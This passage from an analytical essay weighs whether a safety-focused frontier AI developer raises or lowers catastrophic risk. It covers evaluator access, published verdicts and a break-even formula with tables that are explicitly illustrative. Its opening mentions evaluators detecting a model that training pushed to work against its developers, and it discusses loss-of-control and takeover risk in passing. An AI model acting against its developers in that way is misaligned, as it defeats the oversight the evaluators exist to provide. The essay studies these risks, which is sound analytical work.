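These projects are still useful. If training encourages a model to work against its developers, Apollo Research may be able to detect this before OpenAI releases the model. But none of the four groups has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI has started to admit outsiders but hasn't yet given them the access that Altman promised.

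OpenAI's staff may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Even evaluators with full access to a model would have only weak methods for testing it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. A developer's own researchers face the same difficulty.

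If the pledges lead other frontier companies to let researchers in on good terms, a safety-focused developer can no longer justify building models by saying that it needs something to study. It could still argue that those companies let researchers in only because it did so first. Altman made his pledge after Amodei made his, which fits that argument, though OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack.

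A law could make access depend less on any company's example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes mandatory testing of models above a computing threshold by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Such a law would guarantee outside testing, but not access for every kind of safety research.

### Spending everything on safety

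Some critics propose that a developer stop building stronger models and spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination with rivals. It could study the models it already has and negotiate access to newer ones. Even if it eventually ran out of money, it would have done far more safety research than a company that spends most of its budget on capabilities.

The most practical objection is that the company might run out of money quickly. Customers would have less reason to pay for its models as rivals improved, especially once open-weight models caught up, which has recently taken about four months on average. If the company had signed long contracts for computing power, it would have to keep paying for that power or find somebody else to take it. A safety research group needs much less money. METR, which doesn't have to train frontier models, raised commitments of about $71 million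 in six months. The proposal is therefore more realistic for a company with large reserves and few long-term obligations.

The developer's research would also become less relevant if it had only its old models to study. Anthropic warned in 2023 that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It also wanted an organisation that knew how to build new safety methods into real products. Access to rivals' models would help the research, but the rivals would decide whether to use the methods.

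A developer that left the frontier might also lose the influence over rivals that Amodei attributes to the leading company. An organisation can have influence without a frontier model. METR, for example, has staff inside Anthropic and helped investigate OpenAI. But METR needs the companies' continued permission to do this work, and a former competitor might find that permission harder to get.

Anthropic once followed a course between these two. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it to the public only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. A post discussed in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing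 the frontier. The need for safety research can more easily justify keeping a strong model in-house than releasing the best one on the market.

### Whether the research makes up for the added risk

Anthropic acknowledged in a 2023 essay that safety research on large models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It called this a difficult trade-off but didn't estimate either side. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that it doesn't discuss the company's incentives to accelerate or how its actions would affect other developers.

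In the earlier example, where the replacement world has a 33.0 percent probability of catastrophe, the invented company's acceleration and race effects together multiply the hazard by 1.24. To offset this, its research must cut the industry's hazard by about 19 percent beyond what other researchers would have achieved without it.

Suppose the research cuts hazard by 25 percent in total. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how the result depends on the share of that cut other people would have achieved with older models, open-weight models or outside access. It leaves out any benefit from the company handling its own models more carefully.

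| Cut in hazard that others would have achieved | Extra cut from the company's research | Probability of catastrophe with the company | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 31.1% | −1.9 |
| 5% | 21% | 32.4% | −0.6 |
| 15% | 12% | 35.5% | +2.5 |
| 25% | 0% | 39.1% | +6.1 |

The company has no net effect on risk if others would have achieved a cut of about 7 percent without it, a little over a quarter of the total. With better access, outsiders would achieve more, so the company's research would do less to justify building frontier models even if it were just as good. To start estimating how much others would achieve, a developer could repeat its main safety experiments on a model four months older and on the best open-weight model, then publish all the results.

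## Overall verdicts and what would have to be true

Several people have published overall verdicts on whether a safety-focused frontier developer raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. They disagree, and none of them quantifies all three effects. A break-even calculation shows what would have to be true for each verdict to hold.

### Published judgements

The blogger Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *A frontier AI company should shut down* that one of the leading companies, no matter which, should close and announce that it doesn't want to build something that kills everyone. He expects governments to pay attention and other companies to see that coordination might be possible. He admits that the closure probably wouldn't lead to a general slowdown or good regulation by itself, but thinks it has a better chance of doing so than what the companies are doing now.

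Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic to help decide its models' character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) calls the company "net positive in expectation", though he is less sure of this than he would like. He thinks frontier companies can do some useful things better than others can, such as sharing evidence of dangerous behavior and alignment research on the newest models, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He believes these benefits outweigh its part in speeding up AI, intensifying the race and deploying risky systems.

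Holden Karnofsky makes a similar case in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He says Anthropic can make precautions easy enough for rivals to adopt, and use its models to inform the world about the risks. He is married to Anthropic's president and says he is "not exactly a neutral party". He and Carlsmith both made their judgements before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

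Critics on online forums often reach the opposite conclusion. One argues that the race will end only when the leading companies stop mattering, and that every additional company makes this harder. Another thinks that a superintelligence controlled by Anthropic would be slightly less likely to kill everyone than one controlled by a rival, but that Anthropic still does harm by adding competition.

Some verdicts don't compare the world with a given developer to the world without it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon's charge that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That could be true of every company even if closing one of them made no difference to the risk.

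| Who | Acceleration effect | Safety margin effect | Race effect | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens | Omits it | Assumes it is small, because company safety research achieves little | Assumes that closing would encourage restraint | None |
| Carlsmith | Counts it as a harm, without a size | Assumes the company's good actions outweigh the harms | Counts it as a harm, without a size | A double-digit chance that AI destroys humanity's future |
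| Karnofsky, in 80,000 Hours | Estimates that it is slight | Assumes it is large | Assumes rivals wouldn't slow down | Roughly even odds that AI goes well |
| Forum critic of added competition | Doesn't separate it from competition | Assumes a small benefit | Assumes a larger harm | Harm of 75 per dollar, against 100 for an average company |

Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's numbers describe the total danger from AI, not Anthropic's contribution to it. The critic's two figures compare companies, but they support his conclusion only if rivals would replace less than three quarters of Anthropic's spending. If Anthropic closes and others replace 70 percent of its dollars, with each new dollar doing 100 units of harm, closing adds 70 units of harm for every 75 it prevents and so helps slightly. If others replace 80 percent, closing does harm. The critic also isn't confident in the figures. He sees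 a substantial chance, though less than 50 percent, that Anthropic is the worst company of all, because its reputation for safety could make regulation seem unnecessary.

### The break-even sum

All the inputs in this calculation are illustrative. Let m be the number of months by which the company brings capabilities forward, and v the share of the hazard that one month of delay removes. Let b be the race factor, which is above 1 if rivals become more dangerous in response to the company and below 1 if they become less so. The replacement's systems would carry a fraction f of the industry's hazard, and the company's own systems carry a fraction c less hazard than those would. The company has no net effect on risk if

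e^(vm) × b × (1 − f × c) = 1

Solving for c gives the safety advantage it needs:

c = (1 − e^(−vm) ÷ b) ÷ f

With three months of acceleration, a v of 6 percent (the rate that follows from Gan's takeoff model) and no race effect, the company's care must lower the industry's hazard by about 16 percent, because e^(−0.18) is 0.835. If f is one third, the company's own systems must be 49 percent less hazardous than its replacement's. If rivals also race harder and b is 1.10, the required reductions rise to 24 percent for the industry and 72 percent for the company's systems.

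The table repeats the sum with other illustrative inputs, keeping f at one third. The last two rows assume that delay raises the hazard.

| Value of a month, v | Months brought forward | Race factor, b | Break-even change in the industry's hazard | Break-even hazard of the company's systems, relative to its replacement's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3 | 1.00 | −16% | −49% |
| 6% | 3 | 1.10 | −24% | −72% |
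| 6% | 3 | 0.90 | −7% | −22% |
| 6% | 1 | 1.00 | −6% | −17% |
| 6% | 1 | 1.10 | −14% | −43% |
| 6% | 1 | 0.90 | +5% | +14% |
| −2% | 3 | 1.00 | +6% | +19% |
| −2% | 3 | 1.10 | −3% | −10% |

A plus sign means the company could be that much more dangerous than its replacement without raising the total risk. For example, with one month of acceleration, a company that makes rivals 10 percent less hazardous could be up to 14 percent more dangerous than its replacement. Published safety research that cut everyone's hazard by 10 percent, beyond what others would have achieved, would have the same effect on the sum as a race factor of 0.90.

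### Where the verdict turns

Anthropic's systems came out 19 percent less hazardous than OpenAI's under the invented rule for converting safety grades into hazard. A company with that advantage and a third of the hazard breaks even if it brings capabilities forward by about 1.1 months and has no effect on the race. If the advantage applies to only a fifth of the hazard, because neither company has solved the problems behind the rest, the company breaks even at about six days of acceleration.

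Nobody has measured the race factor, and a value of 1.10 would change the verdict. Even a company that didn't accelerate AI at all would then have to be 27 percent safer than its replacement, so a 19 percent advantage would be too small at any positive value of a month.

A company can also offset only so much acceleration by making its own systems safe. If it accounts for a third of the hazard, perfectly safe systems would remove that third. At 6 percent a month, that would offset 6.8 months of acceleration with no race effect, or 5.2 months with a race factor of 1.10. Beyond that, the company can lower the total risk only by making other companies' systems safer.

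The safety margin the company needs also depends on its share of the hazard. With three months of acceleration and no race effect, a company with half the hazard would need systems 33 percent safer than its replacement's, while one with a fifth would need systems 82 percent safer.

The probability of catastrophe, by contrast, doesn't affect the break-even point as long as v stays the same. Suppose a company brings capabilities forward by three months, builds systems 30 percent safer than its replacement's and doesn't affect the race. If the probability of catastrophe without the company is 33 percent, the company adds 2.0 percentage points, and if it is 5 percent, the company adds 0.4 points. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree on whether the company raises the risk. Carlsmith's double-digit estimate implies that the stakes are high, but we can't use it to work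 out whether the company raises or lowers the risk.

### Disagreements about numbers

Karnofsky thinks progress would slow slightly if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. One forum critic thinks Anthropic's work on automating AI research could by itself take years off the time remaining. Much of this disagreement is about the replacement share, or how much of the work others would do anyway. If Anthropic shortened the time remaining by a year, and each month were worth 6 percent of the hazard, the industry's hazard would have to be 51 percent lower to compensate.

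They also disagree about how much an extra month would help. Karnofsky wants AI to slow down now, but thinks a delay ten years ago would have been worth less because people weren't doing much with the time. One forum defender of Anthropic goes further and says it was good that GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out early. He argues that if companies had scaled up language models later, they would have had better chips and moved faster through the dangerous stage. This implies that an extra month back then had negative value, so the negative rows of the table would apply to those early months, though not necessarily to the months just before the most powerful systems arrive.

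Dickens and Karnofsky differ most on safety research. Dickens says the companies' research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, while Karnofsky expects the same kinds of precautions to become far more important as models improve.

They disagree about the direction of the race effect. Karnofsky says most of the other players would race whatever Anthropic did, and that he would be embarrassed if they secretly wanted to slow down. Carlsmith likewise thinks the race isn't a simple prisoner's dilemma, because too many of the other players would charge ahead. Altman's suggestion of a joint pause in September 2026 is some evidence against this view in OpenAI's case, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic stopped alone, because the pause he proposed would include rivals.

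Dickens's case depends less on rivals' immediate reaction than on whether a shutdown makes a common rule more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of catastrophe is 33 percent with the company open and would rise to 35 percent if it closed quietly. If a common rule would halve the risk, closing with a public warning would have to make that rule about 11 percentage points more likely to bring the risk back down to 33 percent. Dickens's argument requires an estimate of this increase, but he doesn't give one.

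One of his readers suggests the warning could backfire if a rival's chief executive told investors that AI is now so powerful that a competitor shut itself down, and promised a safer method. The closure would then attract money to the field, as an impressive product does. Other readers doubt that people would believe the company's reasons for closing, especially if it seemed to be losing the race or a fight with the White House.

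### Disagreements about the replacement world

Other disputes would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. A forum contributor who is uncertain about Anthropic's overall effect points out that without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be at the frontier. He asks whether the field would then have had as many safety tests, as much money for safety work, or a company as willing to act on biological risks. Showing that Anthropic accelerated AI doesn't answer those questions.

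Carlsmith feels worse about the current AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but warns that the comparison must include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He also thinks the company may already employ too many people who care about safety. If those people would have made several other companies safer, the replacement-level developer would be more careful than today's rivals appear to be.

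Karnofsky considers two cases. If only Anthropic left the field, safety-minded people at other companies could stay where they were. If everyone who shares his fears left, the field would lose more capability researchers, but the remaining companies would also lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous release. He estimates that this larger departure would slow the field slightly and thinks the overall result would be bad, but that doesn't establish that closing only Anthropic would be bad.

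The critic who wants fewer companies argues that closing Anthropic might do little by itself but make it easier to stop OpenAI next, and then Google DeepMind. A defender replies that one large company may be harder to stop than two half its size, and the remaining company could well grow that large if it inherited Anthropic's staff and computing power. This disagreement is partly about numbers, but someone who compares only today's world with the same world minus Anthropic will overlook it.

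Mergers are another alternative. The defender thinks the risk would not fall if OpenAI took over Anthropic, because he trusts OpenAI's leaders less and other companies would keep racing. He thinks it would fall if Alphabet, Google's parent company, took over both, because Alphabet has better security and less commercial need for rapid progress. So he can consistently believe that Anthropic's founders made a good choice and that combining all three companies would now be safer.

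The result depends most on whether we compare keeping the company with never having founded it or with closing it now. In the earlier invented example, a company that had existed for years brought capabilities forward by eight months and made rivals 20 percent more hazardous. To break even, it would have to lower the industry's hazard by 48 percent. If a third of the hazard would otherwise come from the company's replacement, and its own systems were half as dangerous, its research and example would still have to make rivals' systems nearly 50 percent less hazardous. Even if it fell short, the company could still be worth keeping open today.

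Dickens's readers suggest that a company already at the frontier could stop building more powerful models but keep selling and improving the ones it has, rather than close entirely. This would leave fewer assets for others to take over than a full closure would. One commenter expects that if the company closed, the government would demand its models, chips and research. Another puts the chance that this wouldn't happen at perhaps 50 percent.

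### When a developer should drop out

Both sides accept that the answer could change. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race on its own and turn to advocacy or public alignment research, but he doesn't say how to tell when that time has come. Dickens asks people who would close a company later, but not now, to say under what conditions, and how anyone could know that the company would follow through.

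The break-even calculation could provide one such condition. An illustrative company accounts for a third of the hazard, builds systems 30 percent safer than its replacement would, and has no race effect. It raises total risk if it brings capabilities forward by more than about 1.8 months. A growing lead can push the company past that limit. If the lead also raises its share of the hazard to half, the limit rises to 2.7 months because its precautions protect against more of the danger.

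This is a problem for people who want the most careful company to be ahead. They value a lead because the company can use the time for precautions while rivals catch up. That would restore some of the time the world lost to the company's acceleration, but using the lead to get further ahead would not. A developer could publish how much acceleration would make it stop, and let an outside evaluator judge when it had reached that limit.
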